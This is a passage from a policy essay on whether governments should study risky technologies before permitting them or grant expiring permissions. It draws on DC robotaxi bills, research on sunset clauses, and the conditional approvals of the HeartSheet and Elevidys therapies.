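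The committee rejected the bill on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes a debate about job losses and public safety. The result is some evidence against a simple version of the entrenchment argument, since Waymo had spent more than a year testing and lobbying in the city and still lost. But the argument also predicts this result for a technology that has not yet been permitted, because few residents rely on it and thousands of drivers' jobs depend on keeping it out.

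### Missing data and unfinished studies

A study done before a technology is in use may lack the data it needs. RAND's 275-million-mile calculation is the clearest example, but smaller questions have the same problem. Allen's bill required DDOT to analyze, within 180 days of the law taking effect, how deployment had affected taxi and rideshare drivers, including any job losses. The first commercial permits had to be available by the same deadline, so DDOT would have had to measure the effects of a local industry that barely existed.

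California's truck bills would have required the DMV to recommend whether to remove the human operator, using local evidence from trucks that all had one. Disengagement reports show when a person took over, but not what would have happened if nobody had been there. The DMV could have looked to Texas, Arizona and Arkansas, where Buckley and colleagues note that automated freight operations are under way. But this works only if some states go first, and their roads and weather may differ from California's.

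Poor data weakens the case for studying first. In the earlier example, suppose a study done before use detects only half of harmful technologies, and the government permits the other half for the remaining eight years. The expected value of studying first then falls from 560 to 440, and permitting first is better unless the chance of failing to withdraw a harmful technology is above 83%.

Supporters of studying first can respond by proposing limited use, as the DMV's staged permits would allow, while the technology still has few customers and employees to defend it. But a small fleet drives too few miles for researchers to measure its death rate, so getting that evidence may mean letting the technology become somewhat entrenched.

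The other objection is that an agency can block a technology by never finishing its study. City Journal, a magazine published by the conservative Manhattan Institute, argues that safety fears in D.C. amount to a permanent ban because nobody has tied them to a standard that Waymo could meet. When the April 2026 report came out, the study the council had ordered was about three and a half years late. In the example, a delay that long reduces the value of studying first to 315, below the 400 that permitting first is worth even if nobody can ever withdraw the permission.

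A legislature can reduce this risk by funding the study in the same law that orders it, by giving the work to an outside body, or by stating in advance what result would be good enough. It could also grant permission automatically if the agency misses its deadline, but then an understaffed agency could let an unsafe product onto the road. Allen's bill was milder in how it handled late decisions on permit applications. If DDOT took longer than 90 days, it would have to explain the delay in writing, and any permit it granted would last longer to make up for the lost time.

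A finished study might not have settled the matter in D.C. either. DDOT could estimate how many drivers would lose work and how many crashes robotaxis would prevent, but council members would still have to decide how many lost jobs they would accept for safer streets. A legislator who opposes robotaxis because of those jobs can ask for more safety evidence without intending to be persuaded by it.

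## The case for permission that lapses unless the evidence comes in

A legislature can permit a technology early, on a limited scale, and have the permission lapse at a set time unless the evidence comes in. The same law specifies what question the study must answer, what data the researchers get and how the answer will affect the permission. This approach is meant to avoid both permitting a technology and then ignoring the study, and waiting for a study that never arrives.

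Florida's 2012 law could have banned self-driving cars from public roads except under a three-year permit. Manufacturers would have had to report every mile and crash, and an outside body would have compared the cars' injury rate with that of human drivers. The permits would have ended unless the cars did at least as well. By RAND's figures, a fleet would have had to drive 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone to pass, about three times as far as Google's cars drove in six years. So whoever sets the end date also has to work out how much use the study needs, and permit that much.

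### Experimental legislation

Legal scholars call this kind of law experimental legislation. *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (Ranchordás, 2016) defines experimental regulations as rules that last for a fixed time, apply to a limited group or area chosen on objective criteria, and are evaluated. Limiting who takes part reduces the risk and leaves a comparison group outside the experiment. A government could, for example, raise the weekend speed limit on some highways and compare traffic and air quality there with those on highways that keep the old limit.

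The length of a permission has to suit the industry. Ranchordás gives the example of US tax credits for renewable energy, which lasted three years at a time although a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop. Investors could not count on the credits, and long-term investment slowed. A technology company with an expiring permission would similarly hesitate to build a factory it might have to close. This is partly an advantage to someone worried about entrenchment, since fewer factories mean fewer people defending the permission when it comes up for renewal. But if companies hold back too much, researchers will have little use of the technology to study.

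Several American governments took roughly this approach to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. Virginia gave them temporary authority in 2014 while its motor vehicle department collected information for a permanent law. Portland, Oregon, began a four-month pilot, extended it, and then adopted permanent rules on insurance, citywide service and access for disabled passengers. Ranchordás recommends the approach for fast-changing industries that pose no great danger to health or safety as long as firms meet suitable requirements. It is less clear that the approach suits a technology whose early failures could kill people.

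Ranchordás would let regulators depart from an experiment's results, but only if they give reasons. In 1975 a US appeals court enforced a duty of this kind against the Federal Power Commission, which had repeatedly extended an experiment with advance payments for natural gas. The court sent the case back because the commission had not properly evaluated the experiment's results. A duty to give reasons is a fairly weak constraint, and it works only against agencies, since an American legislature can normally renew a statute without giving any.

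Many legal experiments have been badly designed or carried out. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, reports that more than 50 Dutch statutes allowed such experiments by 2018. In 2019 the French Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, reviewed two decades of French experiments. It found that some had contradictory objectives or badly chosen samples, and that officials had extended some measures to everyone before the evaluation. Officials had also used some experiments to support decisions they had already made.

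In 2012 the Dutch government let dentists set their own prices as an experiment, but it did so nationwide, which left no comparison group. It then ended the experiment early under political pressure. Another experiment let Dutch universities give doctoral students scholarships instead of employment contracts, but only the University of Groningen signed up, so nobody could separate the effect of the scholarships from that of anything else about Groningen. The Netherlands has also made some experiments permanent despite clearly negative results, according to Ranchordás, so political pressure can evidently prolong a trial as well as cut it short.

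Ranchordás therefore wants lawmakers to settle in advance the hypothesis, the comparison group, the evaluator, how to gather the data, and the circumstances that would justify ending or extending the trial. The French council added that a government should set up its data collection before launch and, ideally, gather the same data from a comparable place outside the experiment. Regulatory sandboxes, in which selected firms serve customers under relaxed rules, often lack a representative sample too.

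### How rarely agencies learn and then change their rules

Planned adaptation is a looser version of the same idea. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses the term for a policy that the government has committed in advance to reconsidering from scratch, with an organized effort to gather new evidence for that review.

Researchers collected 32 US federal initiatives that supposedly involved revisiting old rules, most of them at agencies responsible for health, safety or the environment. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the agency had carried them out, or because the changes were minor. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other agencies had changed rules without gathering new evidence, and others had gathered evidence but left their rules as they were. The vehicle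 safety regulator NHTSA, for instance, had published a series of evaluations of its safety rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

The five remaining programs covered air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. McCray and colleagues call the long-standing drug safety program a weak form of planned adaptation, because doctors had little incentive to report side effects. The nutrition reviews had lost their regular funding and went ahead only when someone could find sponsors.

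The air quality program is the best developed. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on major pollutants every five years. Each review has several steps:

1. EPA research staff summarize the science on a pollutant's health effects.
2. A committee of outside scientists checks the summary.
3. EPA policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit.
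4. The head of the agency decides.

Congress also paid for a ten-year research program on the fine particles in soot and smoke, which researchers designed to inform the coming reviews. When studies linked smaller particles to the worst health effects, the EPA stopped regulating all airborne particles together and set limits for those under 10 micrometers, and later for those under 2.5. The reviews led the EPA to tighten some pollution limits and relax others. The agency missed its five-year deadlines, and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed.

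In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the FAA decides what to change. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics alleged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the board's advice. The board has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them. All five programs separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide how to respond to it.

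McCray and colleagues found that agencies practiced planned adaptation only where someone outside the agency had imposed it. Officials worried that companies would resist a rule that might soon change, that revising it would make the agency look weak, and that they lacked the resources to reopen old decisions. The researchers also suspected that companies prefer a stable bad rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups expect better-funded companies to beat them each time a rule is reopened.

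The survey's five out of 32 should not be read as a success rate, because the search was informal and looked for a type of arrangement without measuring whether it made anyone safer. The survey does show that governments can learn and revise on a rough schedule, even when the stakes are high. But it provides little evidence about expiry, because when the EPA's reviews were late, the old limits stayed in force and went on protecting people. If a permission stays in force while its review is late, people remain exposed to any danger the review was supposed to find.

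Interest has since spread to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference where participants applied the idea to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, proposes that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US agencies, routinely check the costs and benefits of major rules after they take effect. Manns would start with a pilot study to test whether such reviews work.

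### Evidence on sunset clauses

Governments have more experience with expiry dates. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982, according to McMurtry's *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002). The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the process in Texas. An agency evaluates itself, a sunset commission's staff do their own analysis, and the commission holds hearings and recommends keeping, reforming or abolishing the agency. If lawmakers do nothing, the agency ends. The commission reviewed 13 bodies in its 2024–25 cycle.

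These laws set expiry dates for agencies, and sometimes for their rules. Letting an agency or rule expire may remove a restriction, whereas letting a permission expire would restore one. The evidence from these laws is therefore only indirectly relevant to expiring permissions, but it can help show whether an expiry date wins votes for a law and whether the date has any effect once the law has passed.

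In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested whether people support laws that expire unless they are shown to work. They recruited 1,639 American adults online in 2019 and randomly assigned each of them one proposed federal law, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. The law was liberal, neutral or conservative. It had either no sunset clause, a standard sunset, under which it would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, or a conditional sunset, under which it would expire after five years unless a federal department certified that it had worked.

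Neither kind of sunset changed overall support. The effects appeared only when the researchers looked at who was reading what. These are the average levels of support among people reading a law from the other side, on a scale of 1 to 7:

| | No sunset | Five-year sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals on conservative laws | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives on liberal laws | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

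Liberals became less hostile to conservative laws, while conservatives did not move toward liberal ones. This difference could easily fail to replicate, because some groups had only about 60 people and the researchers did not correct for running many tests. The participants were also online volunteers, not legislators. Tying the expiry to evidence won barely more support than setting a plain date.

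Underhill and Ayres also describe Fagan and Bilgel's study of real bills. In a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress, 13% of those with a sunset became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones. Using a statistical model, Fagan and Bilgel attribute part of that gap to the sunsets. But sponsors may add sunsets to the kinds of bill that tend to pass anyway, and a model can only partly correct for that.

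*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) used about 60 years of state data to compare income changes in states that adopted sunset laws with changes over the same years in states that had not. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adoption was associated with a rise of about 27% in economic output per person, roughly $9,000, within ten years. Another version of the estimate is 59.8%, or $14,000.

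The estimate that reviewing state agencies makes a state a quarter richer is hard to believe. It falls meaningfully when the researchers drop states that lack a good match, and some groups of states show small or negative effects. Quandt also works for the Cicero Institute, a think tank that advocates this kind of reform. With a more cautious method, which compares each state with a weighted average of similar states, only Tennessee shows a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* notes that Tennessee's law is unusually strict because new administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them.

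Quandt concludes that sunsets work when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal requires a deliberate decision. That is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from one state, and economic output can't show whether an expiry date ever stopped something dangerous.

### Why renewal becomes routine

The obvious objection to an expiring permission is that governments will keep renewing it. Ranchordás concedes that lawmakers repeatedly renewed most of the state sunsets of the 1970s and 1980s. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey in which twelve states had given up sunset reviews, partly because of their cost and intensive lobbying by vested interests. Congress has likewise kept extending its ban on safety rules for space passengers.

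Some sunset provisions are designed to be easy to renew. In 2025 the president ordered US agencies to put expiry dates on energy regulations. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) explains that, after public comment, agencies may extend each date by up to five years, as many times as they see fit.

Legislators may benefit from repeated renewals. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar, whose work Underhill and Ayres discuss, argues that a sunset lets them extract concessions from interest groups that stand to lose a favorable law. A company whose permission is expiring has to ask legislators for it again, and may donate to their campaigns when it does. Both sides can then be content with a temporary permission that keeps being renewed.

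Careful drafting can make this harder. In one form of conditional sunset, a good result allows the legislature to renew the law, but it still has to vote. In another, a good result keeps the law in force automatically. The automatic form protects a useful technology from gridlock and leaves legislators no renewal vote to sell, but it also makes the evaluator a more attractive target for lobbying. Under either form, the legislature can still amend the condition. Conditional sunsets are not yet widely used, though Japan's expiring approvals for cell and gene therapies are a related arrangement.

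### What a trigger is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the timing of a report and on whether anyone acts on it. Unlike the example in the case for studying first, it allows the study to be wrong about a good technology. The harm that a study avoids is:

harm avoided = *p* × *s* × *b* × *h* × (*L* − *t*)

Here *p* is the chance that the technology is harmful, *s* is the chance that the study detects the harm, and *b* is the chance that the finding changes the permission. The yearly harm is *h*, the technology would otherwise stay in use for *L* years, and the report arrives in year *t*. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *s* is 0.6, *h* is 100 units and *L* is 10 years.

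But the study may wrongly find that a good technology is bad. Suppose this happens to 10% of good technologies, each of which does 60 units of good a year. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 0.1 × *b* × 60 × (*L* − *t*).

| Chance that the finding changes the permission (*b*) | Year of the report (*t*) | Harm avoided | Loss from stopping a good technology | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
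| 0.1 | 2 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 21.6 | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 86.4 | 34.6 | 51.8 |

The study is equally accurate in every row, but its net benefit is 36 times as high in the last row as in the first. A legislature that works to improve the study but ignores the deadline and the trigger may miss most of the benefit.

But a strong trigger also increases the harm a bad study can do. If the study wrongly found more than 25% of good technologies harmful, it would do more harm than good in every row, with the largest net harm in the last. Early studies are also likely to be less accurate, because fewer people have used the technology. If a report in year 2 had only a 30% chance of detecting harm, the net benefit with a strong trigger would be 8.6, less than the 13.0 from waiting until year 8 for the better study.

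The same numbers help explain why lawmakers extend deadlines. Suppose the report never arrives, and its absence is not evidence about whether the technology is harmful. Each year without the technology avoids an expected 20 units of harm (0.2 × 100) but gives up an expected 48 units of good (0.8 × 60). Even a well-meaning legislator whom nobody had lobbied would extend the permission if they considered only the coming year. Companies can predict this, so the threat of a lapse may not make them hurry.

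If the report is late, the law could freeze the number of users instead of ending the permission. This would be easier to carry out, keep most of the benefit, and stop the technology from becoming more entrenched. An expiring permission can also penalize companies for delays they didn't cause. In Washington, D.C., a city agency was years late with its report, and the robotaxi companies would have lost their permission as a result. It would be fairer, and probably more effective, to require the company to supply the data and fund the work by a set date, and to have someone independent judge the results.

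### What each position predicts

If Thierer and others who would deploy first are right, mandated studies of medical therapies, self-driving cars, drones and financial technology should mostly have found the technology acceptable or repeated what people already knew. Lawsuits, recalls and bad publicity should have corrected the serious mistakes, and governments that waited should have given up benefits without learning much. A study that uncovered serious harm that courts and customers had missed would count against this view.

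If those who want risky technology studied before it is authorized are right, we would expect to find that permissions expanded while the mandated studies were still running, that reports came late, and that bad findings led to a warning label or to nothing. We would also expect companies and customers to have got permissions extended when they were due to expire. A regulator taking a widely used product off the market because of a mandated study would be evidence against their view.

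If the case for expiring permissions is right, the results should depend on how lawmakers wrote the law. A bad or missing study should have narrowed or ended the permission where they fixed the date, the question, the data and the consequence in advance, while similar findings should have changed little where they left these open. This position is doubtful if regulators waived the preset consequences once the evidence turned out badly, or if permissions with such consequences fared no differently from those without them.

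A permission may have stayed unchanged because the technology was safe or because it had powerful defenders, so the most informative cases are those in which a study found harm or never appeared. Even in those cases, governments may attach expiry dates mainly to products they already doubt. Permissions with expiry dates would then end more often than others even if the dates had no effect.

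## Does a bad result end the permission? Gene and cell therapies

Japan and the United States both allow some gene and cell therapies onto the market before anyone knows whether they work, on condition that the maker then studies whether they do. Japan's approval expires on a set date unless the maker reapplies with evidence, while the US approval continues until the regulator withdraws it or the maker gives it up.

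Japan and the United States have each had a product whose required study missed its main goal. Japan's regulators ended the approval of HeartSheet, a treatment for heart failure. The FDA approved Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, for more patients.

### What happens if nobody acts

Japan's scheme began in 2014 and covers "regenerative medical products", a legal category for cell and gene therapies. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Guidance for Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2024) explains which products qualify. The product must be inherently variable, as living cells are, and early trials must give reason to predict that it will work. Its side effects must not be severe enough to make it worthless. The health minister may then approve it for up to seven years and attach conditions. Before the period ends, the maker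 must apply again with evidence from patients treated since the approval. If that evidence does not confirm that the product works, the approval expires.

A product can stay on sale past its original end date. The seven-year limit applies to the period the minister first sets, and another paragraph of the same article lets the minister extend that period. The minister extended HeartSheet's from five years to eight. Its maker reapplied in September 2023, the month the eight years ran out, and kept the product on sale until July 2024 while regulators considered the application.

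In the United States, accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or other indirect measure (such as tumor shrinkage) used in place of the outcome patients care about (such as longer life). The company must then run a confirmatory study to test whether the expected benefit is real. If the study fails, the approval does not end automatically. The FDA has to start the process of withdrawing it, and the company can contest the decision.

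Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, partly because companies had failed to comply with earlier requirements, according to *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2024). The FDA can now require a confirmatory study to be under way before it approves a drug. It must set the study's conditions by the time of approval, and these can include enrollment targets and a completion date. The company must report progress about every six months. The act also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval, though the FDA still has to decide to use it. Under that procedure, the company gets notice, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment.

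The European Union's conditional marketing authorization lasts one year. When the company applies to renew it, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reassesses the product's benefits and risks and checks progress on the outstanding studies. Regulators therefore have to decide every year whether to renew the authorization, though renewal can become routine, as it can with other sunset clauses.

### HeartSheet

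Terumo, a Japanese medical company, developed HeartSheet with Osaka University. It was for people with severe heart failure caused by poor blood supply to the heart, whom standard drugs and surgery had not helped. Doctors took a piece of muscle from the patient's thigh, and Terumo grew muscle-forming cells from it. Hospital staff then made the cells into thin sheets. A surgeon opened the patient's chest under general anesthesia and laid five of the sheets on the heart.

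Terumo won approval for HeartSheet in September 2015 with a trial of seven patients and no comparison group. The trial had no main measure of effectiveness, according to Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) in *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*. Researchers found afterward that the share of its blood the heart's main chamber pumped out with each beat had not changed in five patients and had fallen in two. Terumo also had supporting data from 19 people with related heart conditions, according to Matsui, Israsena and colleagues (2024) in *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*. The government decided it could expect HeartSheet to work, and national health insurance covered it at 14.76 million yen per treatment, about $99,000.

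In return, Terumo had five years to follow every patient who received HeartSheet and compare them with similar patients who did not. The main question was how long people went before dying of heart disease.

#### An optimistic assumption

To decide how many patients it needed, Terumo had to guess how well HeartSheet worked. A footnote in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) gives the guess. Terumo assumed that over two years, 75% of patients without HeartSheet and 95% of patients with it would avoid death from heart disease. If the two death rates stay in proportion over time, their ratio, called the hazard ratio, is:

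ln(0.95) / ln(0.75) = −0.0513 / −0.2877 ≈ 0.18

Terumo assumed that HeartSheet would cut the rate of cardiac death by 82%, although heart function had not improved in any of the first seven patients. On that assumption, 49 patients in each group would give the study a 90% chance of detecting the benefit.

Suppose instead that HeartSheet halved the death rate, which would still be an excellent result. By the standard formula, Terumo would have needed about 230 patients in each group. With 49 in each, it would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the benefit.

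A small study is cheaper and faster, but it is more likely to be inconclusive. An inconclusive study hurts a company if its approval expires. In the United States, approval continues by default, so a company can keep selling its product after an inconclusive study and has less to lose from running one that is too small.

Although the study was small, fewer than ten patients had joined halfway through the five years, according to Matsui and colleagues. Terumo said that agreeing contracts with hospitals had taken longer than expected, and the ministry granted three more years in January 2019. Of the first 60 patients who gave muscle, 49 received the transplant. For nine of the others, the cells Terumo grew did not meet its specifications.

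#### Comparing patients who were not alike

Terumo recruited the comparison group separately, from people with similar heart failure at 17 hospitals, instead of assigning patients to the two groups at random. It could analyze the results of 102 of these patients. They were about ten years older on average than the HeartSheet patients (71 versus 61), so a simple count of deaths would have been misleading.

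The researchers used propensity weighting to make the groups more alike. In its usual form, the method works like this:

1. Use the patients' characteristics to estimate each person's chance of being in the HeartSheet group. Terumo used nine, including age, sex, heart function, severity of symptoms and several blood tests.
2. Count each person more heavily the less likely they were to be in the group they were actually in. A HeartSheet patient with a 20% chance of being in that group counts as 1/0.2, or five people. A comparison patient with the same 20% chance counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 people.
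3. Compare deaths in the two weighted groups.

The weighting reversed the result. Before weighting, 20% of HeartSheet patients and 28% of the comparison group had died of any cause. After weighting, the figures were 26% and 22%. For death from heart disease, the hazard ratio was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 4.4), meaning that HeartSheet patients died at nearly twice the rate of the comparison group.

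Weighting can correct only for recorded characteristics. Surgeons may have turned away patients who looked too frail for an operation, which would make HeartSheet look better than it was. Outside advisers asked the reviewers to discuss whether the adjustment was adequate, and the reviewers reported that the groups also differed in three other ways. One was severe kidney disease, which was more common among HeartSheet patients, so one might expect that adjusting for it would improve HeartSheet's result. But adding all three factors to the adjustment raised the hazard ratio to 2.3.

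The study's interval is compatible with both a 20% reduction in cardiac deaths and a fourfold increase, so the study did not show that HeartSheet killed people. But the interval rules out anything close to the 82% reduction Terumo had assumed, and Terumo had to show a benefit to keep its approval.

#### The refusal

Terumo accepted that the study had missed its main goal but argued that other results showed HeartSheet was working. Among patients whom a standard formula gave at least an 80% chance of living two more years, those with HeartSheet died at half the rate of the others. On forms filled in by doctors, fewer HeartSheet patients had gone into the hospital for heart trouble (21% against 42%). The share with marked or severe symptoms also fell further, from 98% to 26% in a year, compared with a fall from 93% to 65% in the other group.

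Reviewers at the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, which assesses products for the ministry, were not persuaded. Terumo could not calculate the survival formula for 29% of HeartSheet patients and 44% of the others. When a committee of specialists judged the hospital stays, the gap narrowed to 28% against 43%. Patients with HeartSheet also tended to have their first major heart-related event sooner. Terumo's best evidence was the symptom scores, but the doctors who graded symptoms knew which patients had received HeartSheet. A central laboratory that analyzed the heart scans found no greater improvement with HeartSheet.

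On 19 July 2024 a ministry committee decided that HeartSheet should not be approved, and Terumo stopped selling it the next day. A mandated study had led to the end of a permission, which is the strongest of the five degrees of constraint. The reviewers still defended the 2015 decision, writing that the original presumption of benefit was "not inappropriate". Hakariya and colleagues think the system worked properly in 2024 but question whether HeartSheet should have been approved at all. Patients had chest surgery to receive a product that nobody could show had helped them, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had contributed to six deaths.

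HeartSheet is only limited evidence that an expiry date can overcome entrenchment, because few people had much to lose if the permission ended. Surgeons had performed 56 transplants by the time of the review, worth about $5.5 million over eight years at the listed price.

### Japan's other conditional approvals

Collategene, a gene therapy for legs with badly blocked arteries, also left the market, despite better early evidence. AnGes and Mitsubishi Tanabe Pharma developed it, and Japan approved it conditionally in March 2019. In a small trial that compared it with a placebo, leg ulcers improved in all 11 patients who received the therapy and in 2 of the 5 who received the placebo. If the therapy did nothing, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the study after approval failed to show that it worked, and the sponsor withdrew it.

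Two of Japan's first four conditional approvals ended after a required study failed. The other two, Stemirac for spinal cord injury and Delytact for a type of brain tumor, were still within their time limits in November 2024.

Matsui and colleagues argue that once insurance pays for a product, its maker has little reason to produce better data. Patients also have little reason to join a randomized trial if they can get the treatment without one. They may also have to pay part of the cost, and so subsidize the company's research. An expiry date should give the maker a reason to do the study, but the deadline may not feel pressing for several years.

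Japan has since tried to strengthen that incentive through prices. According to Pharma Japan's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet* and its related coverage, the council that advises on medical fees called for rethinking insurance coverage three weeks after the HeartSheet decision. In November 2025 it backed halving the profit allowance in the price of conditionally approved products. New pricing rules followed in January 2026, starting with Elevidys, and an industry group warned that they could discourage research. A lower price until the evidence is in would give the maker a reason to finish the study quickly, and would reduce insurers' losses if the product does not work.

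Japan's parliament also amended the law in May 2025, partly to speed up the commercialization of new products, according to Baker McKenzie's *Amendment of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act in 2025*. Before the amendment, Hakariya and colleagues report, a ministry subcommittee had agreed to let companies apply for conditional approval earlier and to let the ministry withdraw products that failed in later trials. A power to withdraw is weaker than an expiry date because officials have to use it. But Japan kept expiry dates on approvals for cell and gene therapies.

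#### Two approvals in 2026

In 2026 Japan conditionally approved two products made from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed so that they can become other types of cell. Approval of the first, for Parkinson's disease, relied on a trial of seven patients, and approval of the second, RiHEART, relied on a trial of eight. Like HeartSheet, RiHEART comes in sheets that surgeons lay on the heart, and it is for much the same patients. But its maker, Cuorips, grows heart muscle cells from a donor's blood cells.

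After a year, all eight patients had milder symptoms, and four could use at least 10% more oxygen during hard exercise. Only two had a clear improvement in how much blood the heart pumped with each beat. The trial had no comparison group, and the reviewers acknowledged that exercise training, other medicines and the patients' expectations might explain some of the gains. But they expected RiHEART to have "some efficacy". The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2026) recommends approval for seven years.

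Cuorips will have to follow every patient and compare 75 of them with 150 patients who did not receive RiHEART. It argues that randomly assigning people to open-chest surgery would be unethical. The study will be easier to pass than HeartSheet's in two ways:

- HeartSheet had to delay deaths from heart disease. RiHEART has to increase the share of patients whose exercise capacity rises by at least 10% and whose heart does not become noticeably more enlarged. Cuorips expects 40% of its patients to meet this standard, compared with 20% of the others.
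- Terumo tested its result at the usual 5% significance level, while Cuorips will use 10%. This doubles the chance that a useless product passes by luck, from 2.5% to 5%.

Measuring exercise capacity instead of survival is partly reasonable. Deaths are too rare for a study of 75 people to detect a modest improvement in survival, while exercise capacity matters to patients and tends to predict how long they live. But patients will know that they have had the operation, and those who expect to feel better may push harder in an exercise test. Cuorips also chose to measure the heart's size, partly to guard against this. Even if RiHEART passes, its effect on survival could remain uncertain. Regulators have kept the expiry date that ended HeartSheet's approval, but they have made it easier for the maker to meet their requirements.

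### Elevidys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that mostly affects boys. Their bodies cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibers, so they gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die young. The dystrophin gene is too large to fit inside the viruses used in gene therapy, so Sarepta Therapeutics, an American company, designed Elevidys to deliver a shortened version in a single infusion.

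In June 2023 the FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval for boys aged 4 and 5 who could walk. The surrogate endpoint was the amount of shortened dystrophin in their muscles. Elevidys carries the gene for this protein, so finding the protein shows that the gene reached the muscle and was working there, but not that the protein keeps boys walking for longer.

Sarepta's confirmatory trial, EMBARK, was meant to answer that question. It randomly assigned 125 boys aged 4 to 7 to Elevidys or a placebo. After a year, boys who received Elevidys had gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, and boys on the placebo had gained 1.9. If the therapy did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four, so the trial missed its primary endpoint.

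#### What the trial changed

The failure convinced the FDA's reviewers that Elevidys had not shown a clinical benefit, Pink Sheet's *Déjà Vu* reports. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's center for biological products, overruled them, as he had over the first approval. He cited the totality of the evidence, which included better results on secondary measures such as how quickly boys could get up from the floor. But a trial with many measures will often produce some good results by chance, which is why researchers choose the main measure in advance.

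In June 2024 the FDA expanded its approval of Elevidys, even though the mandated trial, EMBARK, had missed its main goal. The FDA gave full approval for patients aged 4 and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those in the same age group who could not, although EMBARK had not included them. Supporters of studying first would expect such an expansion, since the FDA let a new group of patients have the therapy before the required randomized study of that group had shown a benefit.

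#### What the deaths changed

The FDA narrowed its approval of Elevidys after reports that two boys who could not walk had died of acute liver failure. Both had been hospitalized with signs of liver damage within two months of their infusion. The FDA issued a safety warning in June 2025, and Sarepta voluntarily stopped supplying the therapy for patients who could not walk. In November the FDA removed those patients from the approval, added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and advised weekly liver tests for at least three months after treatment.

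A few deaths were enough because they happened soon after treatment and had a plausible connection to it. Sarepta's figures give a rough estimate of the risk. By January 2026 doctors had treated more than 1,200 people, of whom more than 1,050 could walk. Of the roughly 150 who could not, a little over 1 in 100 had died of liver failure.

This gives some support to deploying first and correcting mistakes later, because doctors noticed the harm and the company acted before the regulator changed the label. But incident reports could not have shown whether Elevidys helps. If the therapy does nothing for a boy, he gets weaker, as boys with Duchenne usually do, and his doctor has nothing unusual to report. Only a comparison with untreated boys can reveal that kind of failure.

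The FDA also ordered Sarepta to conduct a new safety study that follows about 200 patients for at least a year. A study of that size can measure fairly common liver damage, but not very rare deaths. If 1 in 1,000 patients who can walk died of liver failure, the study would have an 18% chance of including even one such death.

For patients who cannot walk, the study now comes before sales. Sarepta (2025) announced a study of about 25 of them, who would take an extra drug to suppress their immune systems and protect the liver. Sarepta and the FDA will review the results before deciding whether to resume sales to this group. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* reported earlier that the company and the agency were discussing a study that might restore the wider approval. Sarepta expects the first 12 weeks of data from the full group in early 2027.

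#### Sarepta's case

Sarepta argues that a year was too short to show what Elevidys does. Many boys aged 4 to 7 still gain skills as they grow, even with Duchenne, so a treatment that slows the disease may make little difference until untreated boys start to decline.

In January 2026 Sarepta announced three-year results for 52 boys from EMBARK. Erler (2026), the company's head of patient affairs, wrote to families in *Community Letter* that the boys had done significantly better than an outside comparison group on the movement scale, in getting up from the floor, and in a 10-meter walk or run. The gap had widened over time, as Sarepta would expect if Elevidys slows the disease. The letter does not give the size of the differences.

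EMBARK could not provide its own three-year comparison, because the boys on the placebo were offered Elevidys after the first year. Sarepta instead compared the treated boys with boys outside the trial who had taken steroids, the usual treatment, and describes the two groups as well matched. But the groups may have differed in ways that nobody recorded, such as the quality of their physiotherapy or how hard the boys tried in the tests. By the third year, the families in the trial also knew that their sons had received the gene therapy.

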